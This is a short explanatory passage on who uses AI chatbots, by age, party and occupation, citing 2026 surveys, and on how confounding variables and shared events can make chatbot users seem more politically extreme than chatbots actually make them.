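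AI use varies with age and work. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that most American adults under 30 use chatbots, although they are also the age group most pessimistic about AI's effect on society. *The Politics of AI*, an analysis of Gallup survey data, found that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026. The gap was no longer significant after controlling for education, and it reversed after also controlling for occupation and industry. Researchers who ignored people's jobs might therefore wrongly conclude that using AI makes people vote Democratic.

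Even fewer people ask chatbots about politics. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports on a May 2026 survey of 1,892 American voters. Only 15% said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 68% for news articles.

Simply comparing the views of chatbot users and non-users could be misleading. Suppose a town has 1,000 people. The 200 who follow politics closely hold opinions 4 points from neutral on average, and the other 800 hold opinions 2 points from neutral. Half of those who follow politics closely and a quarter of the rest use a chatbot, which has no effect on anyone's views. Users are then 2.67 points from neutral on average and non-users 2.29, so chatbots seem to make people more extreme. Even if the chatbot had moved every user 0.2 points closer to neutral, users would still look more extreme, at 2.47.

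Surveying the same people over time would control for initial differences between them, but not for events that affect both their opinions and their use of chatbots. Someone alarmed by an election result might become more partisan and also start asking a chatbot about politics. The survey could then make it look as if the chatbot had hardened their views, when the election had caused both changes.
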